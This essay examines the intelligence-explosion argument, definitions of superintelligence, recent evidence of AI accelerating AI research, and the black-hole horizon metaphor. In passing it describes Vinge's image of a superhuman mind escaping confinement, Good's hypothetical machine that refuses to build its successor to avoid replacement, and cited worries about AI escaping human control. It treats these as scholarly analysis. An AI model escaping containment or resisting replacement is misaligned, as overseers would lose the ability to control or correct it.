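# Could an intelligence explosion produce a superintelligence with goals humans cannot anticipate? The argument and the horizon metaphor

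## Intelligence explosion, superintelligence and singularity: what the words mean

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, with each gain in ability making the next easier or faster. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the late 1950s. Many of them expect the loop to end in a superintelligence, an agent much smarter than any human, and some add that nobody could predict what such an agent would do or want. This limit on prediction is often compared to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that no signal from inside can cross.

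Could people, by building machines that build better machines, end up with a mind whose goals they had no means of anticipating? The question is hard to answer partly because writers use "intelligence explosion", "superintelligence" and "singularity" almost interchangeably. An intelligence explosion is a process, and a superintelligence is a kind of agent. "Singularity" can mean an event, a growth curve or a limit on foresight, depending on the writer.

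### The intelligence explosion

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good had the idea by 1959, when he wrote in an IBM report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested that engineers would begin with a machine that had no more potential than a small lizard. A far larger budget would buy the equal of a human baby, and a little more money would buy the equal of a baby Newton. The engineers would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a larger and more economical design.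 He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The most quoted version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also asked, of the later machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This early admission of ignorance about what lies beyond the explosion concerns engineering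 principles. In 1959 he had written about the machines' aims as though people could choose them.

Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, but more recent accounts require less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are among the co-authors, who wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*.) The process can start with systems that are good at AI research and development. They enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it further. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost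 at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. In this account the explosion may come first and might then produce superhuman machines, whereas in Good's 1965 argument a superhuman machine sets off the explosion.

The process behind an intelligence explosion is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, train or rewrite their successors. The critic Eryk Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" is (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The question is fair, because a company's models currently write code and run experiments towards the next model while its staff direct the work. With full recursive self-improvement, AI could repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the industry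 had not reached that point in August 2026, and people still chose the research goals and validated the results.

Parts of the loop are nonetheless in place. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. Salvaggio cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had recently improved about twice as fast as in earlier years. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty".

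### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. A superintelligence might run on a single digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

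Bostrom's definition requires broad ability, so a system that outclasses every mathematician but misjudges people is not a superintelligence. Chan and colleagues think AI may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. The American government now uses the term differently. An executive order of September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A program that recommends films would therefore count as "Super Intelligence". Only Bostrom's definition is useful for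 asking what an agent beyond human ability might want.

"Much smarter" is ambiguous. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge separated two meanings of it in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He was responding to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the captors' time. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for this kind of intelligence, which is like a human mind but faster.

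"Strong superhumanity" means a better kind of mind, though Vinge conceded that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever amount to human insight. The implied answer is no, because speed alone does not turn one kind of mind into another. The analogy is imperfect, since humans keep records and dogs do not. A fast enough society of human-like minds that wrote things down and built on them for millennia might reach insights that one fast mind never would. The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity still matters for prediction. With enough time, people could in principle reach the same conclusions as a weakly superhuman mind, and so could follow them afterwards, but there is no guarantee that they could do so with the conclusions of a strongly superhuman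 one.

Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence rest on the weak model, and some still do. Chan and colleagues calculate that one developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, which is a very large quantity of human-level work. Giella quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, on a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A factor of a thousand has a clear meaning for speed or the number of copies, but no obvious meaning for quality of mind.

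### Singularity

The use of "singularity" in this subject goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge, who quotes this, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence", and AI is only one way to reach it. He also listed computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

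Other writers have since used "singularity" in other senses. The philosopher David Chalmers reports in *The Singularity* that it has become a common name for the intelligence explosion. Some people take it to mean growth towards infinity at a finite date, though Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an explosion can grow faster than any exponential without doing that. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". That would be a very large claim in Vinge's sense, but on Axios' reading, people in the industry mean that machines have begun to speed up their own development.

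Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", sorted the main uses of "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil, John Smart) | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision. |
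| Event horizon (Vernor Vinge) | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, one must be at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion (I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology. Technology that raises intelligence closes the loop. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process soon yields superintelligence. |

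The three core claims are compatible and support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. If the event-horizon school is right, the forecaster is trying to outguess minds beyond human reach. If the explosion school is right, Moore's law would no longer hold, because it reflects how fast human researchers made progress, and research would now run at the speed of transistors. These two schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky's example does not address this. The explosion school predicts that the first smarter-than-human mind will lead rapidly to a vastly smarter one, while the event-horizon school holds that nothing can be known about that period.

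Yudkowsky credits Vinge with the original, event-horizon meaning of "singularity". However, Vinge's paper is milder than the strong claim in the table. He wrote that science-fiction writers had come to see an "opaque wall across the future", but he also guessed at what lay behind it. For instance, he suggested that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

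### Goals, and how today's models come by their dispositions

None of these definitions covers what a superintelligence would want, so discussing its goals requires further terms. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. Describing a machine this way does not require it to have feelings. Good pointed out in 1962 that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated". Hitting the target serves as the missile's final goal, and each turn on the way is instrumental.

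In more complex agents, the same behaviour can come from either kind of goal. Good imagined a selfish machine that declines to design a better one because it does not wish to replace itself. It might value its own existence for its own sake, or it might value only its work and expect the work to suffer if something else took over. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which. The difference matters to anyone hoping to change the machine's mind, because a guarantee that the successor would do the job better should persuade the machine only if its work is all it values.

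Engineers design a missile to seek its target, but developers of today's language models shape behaviour through training rather than writing in goals line by line. In pretraining, they run a vast quantity of text through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well how the text continues. In fine-tuning, they continue with a smaller set of examples of the conduct they want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, people or programs or other models score them, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this sort of feedback. Anthropic also uses a written "constitution" of values in training. In the general method, as TDWI (2026) describes it, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles, the developer trains it on the revised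 answers, and a second model then judges between pairs of new ones. Anthropic expects Claude to reason in human concepts by default because so much of its training material is human text, but warns that the model's outputs may not always match the constitution. In 1965, Good foresaw the outline of this approach, describing a large artificial neural network that learns by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Training produces dispositions that developers have shaped from outside and have to discover largely by testing.

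### The argument in five steps

With the vocabulary in place, the case that the horizon picture compresses can be set out in order.

1. AI improves AI, in a loop that feeds on itself.
2. The result is an agent far smarter than any human in every field.
3. Humans cannot predict this agent's actions.
4. Humans cannot anticipate its goals.
5. So humanity should be cautious about creating it.

A reader can accept or reject each step separately. Some people don't accept the first, Good's feedback loop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the loop's early stages in researchers' present use of AI, while others think this use is closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues for the sceptical view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Others accept the loop but expect it to peter out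 before AI gets far past the best humans. A reader can also believe in superintelligence without believing in the loop, since Vinge's list includes routes through networks and biology.

People might also be unable to predict a superintelligence's actions and still know its goals. A chess player who cannot guess a stronger program's next move still knows that the program is playing to win. The claim that a superintelligence's goals would be unknowable therefore needs its own argument, beyond the unpredictability of its actions.

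The call for caution is also independent of the other claims. Chan and colleagues want governments to have more visibility into automated AI research and to develop ways of constraining it, because AI could outpace society's ability to adapt, escape human control and weaken the checks on those in power. These reasons don't depend on the premise that people cannot anticipate its goals. Vinge accepted most of the picture but doubted that caution could prevent the outcome, because each advance offered such a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought people were free to set the initial conditions, though he admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

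## Would the process end far above the best humans?

In 2010, Chalmers gave the most careful statement of the first two of these five steps, the feedback loop and the agent far above human ability. He broke Good's reasoning into separate premises so that a critic would have to say which was wrong.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any human. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

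1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

All three include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if it covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. He allowed generous timescales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades.

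He gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Even so, he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation doesn't qualify either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Machine learning, the method behind today's models, looks extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or lengthen the training. The premise could still fail if human intelligence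 is a peak with no easy path upwards, or if people's ability to build minds stops at exactly their own level. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible, though he did not rule them out.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict human writing, so a model trained only this way might do no better than the writers. Reinforcement learning could take it further, because a program can check a proof or run a piece of code whether or not any human could have written it. This method works most clearly where answers are easy to check, so gains there may not extend to "every field".

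The third premise is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. A system significantly more intelligent than its maker can design something significantly more intelligent than its maker could, and so on. Chalmers regards the argument's most crucial assumption as what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the series. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

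These percentages assume a scale of intelligence, but there is no agreed scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some stretched or compressed version of that scale. He therefore asks for a scale close enough to the ordinary idea of intelligence that "far greater than human" keeps its meaning.

### A simple model of growth

A small equation shows how much depends on proportionality:

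dI/dt = c × I^r

Here I is intelligence, c sets the initial pace, and r measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up further gains. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives r an intuitive meaning by treating the rate of progress as the design effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, r is 1. If difficulty also rises, in proportion to the square root of intelligence, r is 0.5. If the ratio of effort to difficulty rises more than proportionally with intelligence, r is above 1.

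Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year. After t years, I equals (1 + t/4)² for r = 0.5, e^(t/2) for r = 1 and 1/(1 − t/4)² for r = 1.5.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

At r = 1.5, the formula divides by zero at year four. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and this is the strictest sense of the word in this subject. No physical quantity becomes infinite. The machines would first run short of electricity, chips or useful experiments, and the equation would stop describing them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a famous model from 1960 in which continued growth of this kind made the world's population, now a little over eight billion, infinite by 2026.

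The table also shows why the early stages of an explosion are hard to recognise. After one year the three curves differ by less than 15%, and any real measurement of machine intelligence is less precise than that. Reaching I = 100 takes 36 years at r = 0.5, about nine years at r = 1 and 3.6 years at r = 1.5. In this model, mildly diminishing returns therefore delay superintelligence but don't prevent it. AI would stay near the human level only if there were a ceiling or if returns fell as steeply as the halving gains above.

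### Do the gains run out?

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 1998, in a published discussion of Vinge's idea, that people generally make the easiest improvements first, so a smarter designer inherits a harder list of problems. Thorstad adds figures from other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. An artificial researcher may be quicker, but it would face the same remaining problems.

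But computer chips kept improving throughout those years because the industry spent more and more money and hired more and more people. In an intelligence explosion, the AI would supply the extra researchers, and the outcome would depend on whether their number and skill grew faster than the difficulty of the work. This is the question of r again, and productivity figures alone are not enough to answer it. Thorstad accepts that diminishing productivity may not severely threaten research that goes a little beyond present knowledge. His argument is about growth by many orders of magnitude, over which even a small decline in productivity compounds.

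Yudkowsky thinks returns could be high enough, and he used human evolution to argue for this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the difference evolved within a few million years, a short time for evolution. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer. This gives some reason to doubt that returns collapse just above the ape level or at the human level. It is weaker evidence about how much a still better brain would achieve, because humans owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to language and accumulated culture.

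Chalmers's own evidence for proportionality was the gap between Alan Turing and an average person. He thought a fairly small difference in design ability led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the first years of computing, when few of the easy discoveries had been made, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad's argument is stronger, because one case cannot support a claim about a hundred generations.

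Another of Thorstad's objections is less convincing. He cites research on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. But the chess figure is an Elo rating, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether that rise counts as slow progress depends on the choice of scale, which is the difficulty Chalmers pointed out in his own argument.

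Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and leave the rest unchanged, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because superhuman minds would still have to work through companies, laws and other institutions that change at a human pace. His objection applies more to how quickly the world would change than to how intelligent a system could become inside a data centre. Software research avoids many of these delays, but it still needs computing power for experiments.

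In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated the returns to AI software research, measured as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Above one, AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips; below one, progress would slow. Davidson and Houlden put the figure between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 as the middle value. They gave a software explosion about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of ordinary progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Because the range includes values both below and above one, the estimates are consistent with Thorstad's view as well as with an explosion.

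Few people argue that the upper limit on intelligence lies near human ability. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached that limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal, and a data centre has neither constraint. Physics limits computation, so a limit on intelligence must exist, but nobody has given a good reason to place it just above the best humans.

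Some defenders answer the growth objections by making a weaker claim. The draft *rebooting the singularity*, which replies to recent philosophical critics, proposes only that rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. This hypothesis avoids most of Thorstad's objections because it does not involve machines a thousand times more intelligent than people. For the same reason, it does not establish the second step.

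### "In every field"

The second step covers every field, but an explosion in one ability need not improve the others. Chalmers recognized this and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and the others people care about. He thought calculation might correlate well with measured intelligence, and wisdom less well. Programming skill might also grow without limit while skill in making peace barely improved.

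Chalmers replied to his own worry by arguing that a superb designer of AI systems does not have to be wise if it can build a separate system that is. This works best where the designer can test the result. It can check a new theorem prover's proofs, but to build a wiser adviser it would need a test that tells wisdom from eloquence, and people have no reliable one to give it. Current AI abilities are uneven in roughly this way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence soon, partly because of progress in fields with checkable answers. He also says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits their productivity.

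In other fields the subject matter itself limits performance. Nobody can be much better than a careful child at noughts and crosses, since perfect play is easy and leads to a draw. Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A further 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement. This limit applies to an agent of any intelligence, although the agent might find better instruments or a way to steer the system instead of predicting it. Intelligence also helps less when learning something requires waiting for events. A better scientist can design a better ten-year drug trial but must still wait ten years for it to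 finish.

Taken literally, then, "every field" is too strong. Bostrom's "practically every field" is easier to defend, and the rest of the argument requires only a weaker claim. If an agent were far better than people at research, engineering and strategy, but no better at forecasting next month's weather, we would still have to ask what it would do.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

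Until recently, almost all of this was theory. The best direct evidence now is METR's estimate that the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic has doubled. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

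Even so, the result surprised people who follow the field closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A faster pace of progress becomes an explosion only if the pace keeps rising. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson divides the loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He thinks the METR findings considerably strengthen the case for the first stage, because a modest rise in benchmark scores came with a large rise in useful labour, but only slightly strengthen the case for the second. Progress roughly doubled while the growth of training computation did not speed up, which is evidence against the most extreme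 view of bottlenecks but is compatible with a milder view, in which a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. The case for the third stage looks a bit stronger, since some of the recent gains seem to have come more easily than he expected. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

The doubling has a simpler explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had a similar jump that year, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning probably caused that jump. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 may have been the same improvement arriving later. Each company would then have sped up once, by about the same factor, and neither case would show AI accelerating its own development.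 A second doubling at either company would be much harder to explain this way. METR has an advantage over outside critics because it has access to internal data, but the redactions make it hard to tell how large that advantage is.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining alone, and proposed that developers use the measure, log-perplexity (also known as pretraining loss), to agree on limits. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one gives the model a passage, notes the probability it assigned to each actual next token (a word or part of a word), and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower figure means better prediction.

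Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and rises by about 17% a year at the new one.

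The sevenfold figure overstates the change in AI progress as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, which this measure does not capture. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The slow stretch before 2026 was therefore slow only in pretraining. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

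The cause of the acceleration is also unclear. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this explanation is right, the curve should flatten once the backlog of research has been applied. If the cause is AI systems doing research, the curve should stay steep or get steeper. Results from a few more models should help distinguish the two explanations.

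Whether extra researchers, human or artificial, can keep up such a pace depends on where progress comes from. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. That favours the loop, since AI researchers can supply ideas but not power stations. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would still have to choose carefully which ideas to test.

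"Algorithms" in this sense can include better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on them. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. AI can filter text and write new examples, so it might also improve the data used to train its successors, although it can't create records of events nobody has observed. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and the proportions may differ at that scale.

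### Forecasts

The same evidence has led some forecasters to expect superintelligence much sooner. Early in 2026, Patel would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to equal or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. His reasoning closely follows the first two steps. AI speeds up AI research, which then makes so much progress in a single year that AI soon reaches the same level in other fields. This reasoning depends on the correlation between abilities that Chalmers left open. Equalling the best experts is also a lower standard than Bostrom's "much smarter".

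Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more sceptical. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either probability was high enough to need a plan. They disagree more sharply about the near future. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed.

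## What the horizon metaphor claims and what it borrows from physics

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. We can't tell from either date what the world would be like afterwards, and people who take the horizon metaphor seriously think no forecast could tell us. They usually credit the image to Vinge, but his best-known essay on the subject, from 1993, mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. The image developed over about 25 years, in a mathematician's obituary, a rejection letter and a magazine column, and these texts describe different limits.

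### The first texts

Ulam's recollection of von Neumann appeared in May 1958 in a long tribute in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. It paraphrases a conversation, so nobody can tell how much of the wording is von Neumann's. "Essential singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics, which both men certainly knew. For a complex number z, the function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at z = 0. As z approaches zero, the function neither settles towards a value nor simply grows. Inside any circle around zero, however small, it takes every value except zero infinitely often. Ulam gives no sign that von Neumann meant the phrase in this technical sense, though it would be a good picture of a trend that nobody can extend. The phrase probably had nothing to do with black holes, a term that physicists adopted only in the 1960s.

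Ulam wrote that human affairs "could not continue" in their familiar form, and also left open whether anyone could foresee the new form. A change can end a familiar state and still be predictable, as when a frozen lake used for skating melts in summer. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge read more into the remark, taking von Neumann to mean that the situation would become "unknowable".

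Vinge came to the problem through fiction. His story *Bookworm, Run!* (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to human level. The important sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same treatment. Vinge once proposed a similar story to John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, whose rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later wrote that he had simply extrapolated a technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

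Campbell's objection is that an author would have to think such a character's thoughts before writing them convincingly. This is a narrower difficulty than not knowing the future, because an author who cannot write out a genius's proof can still write that the genius proved the theorem and became famous.

The word "singularity" came to Vinge in 1982, on a conference panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and several science-fiction writers. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that he was probably still speaking when he thought of black holes, from which, in general relativity, one can get only a few types of information. In January 1983 he published a piece in the magazine *Omni* that his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will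 reach an "impenetrable" turning point, which he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this already troubled science-fiction writers, because anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge's 1993 essay describes an "opaque wall" instead of a black hole. Science-fiction writers had always had such a wall, so what was new in the essay was mostly the claim that it was close. Writers had once been able to put it millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable "soon". Galactic empires had once seemed to lie in posthuman territory, and now even interplanetary ones did.

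### Horizon and singularity in physics

A ball thrown upwards from the Earth's surface escapes for good if it leaves at about 11 kilometres a second. At a distance r from the centre of a mass M, the escape speed is √(2GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant. If the same mass is packed into a smaller ball, the escape speed at its surface rises. Setting that speed equal to c, the speed of light, and solving for r gives the Schwarzschild radius:

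r = 2GM/c²

The Schwarzschild radius is about 3 kilometres for the Sun's mass and about 9 millimetres for the Earth's. The Sun's actual radius is roughly 700,000 kilometres.

The derivation uses Newton's theory of gravity, in which light could climb some way out and fall back. Einstein's general relativity gives the same radius for a mass that does not rotate, but every path into the future from inside that radius leads closer to the centre, even for light. The event horizon is the sphere at that radius. Matter and signals can cross it inwards, but nothing can cross it outwards.

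A horizon has no surface to hit. A traveller in free fall feels weightless there, apart from the tidal force, which is the difference in gravity between head and feet. The tidal force at the horizon decreases with the square of the black hole's mass. For a black hole of the Sun's mass, the difference over a height of two metres would be about two billion times the Earth's gravity, and the traveller would die long before arriving. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has the mass of about 4.3 million Suns, it would be roughly a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity. The traveller would notice nothing on crossing, and would reach the black hole's centre in little more than a minute at most. Distant observers would never see the crossing. The traveller's signals would reach them ever later and dimmer, until the signals faded out.

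At the centre of a black hole, the equations of general relativity give infinite density, which is called the singularity. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory has stopped working, and hope that a quantum theory of gravity will replace it there. According to an essay from the Institute for Advanced Study, a theory that ends up dividing by zero is certain to give way to "new laws or regularities". The singularity does not show what those laws are.

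*The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". Hawking was describing the centre of a black hole. In *A Brief History of Time*, he went on to explain that the breakdown would not affect observers who stayed outside the black hole, because no signal from the singularity could reach them. Roger Penrose conjectured in 1969 that the singularities of collapsing stars are always hidden behind horizons. If he was right, these horizons keep the breakdown from affecting predictions about the rest of the universe.

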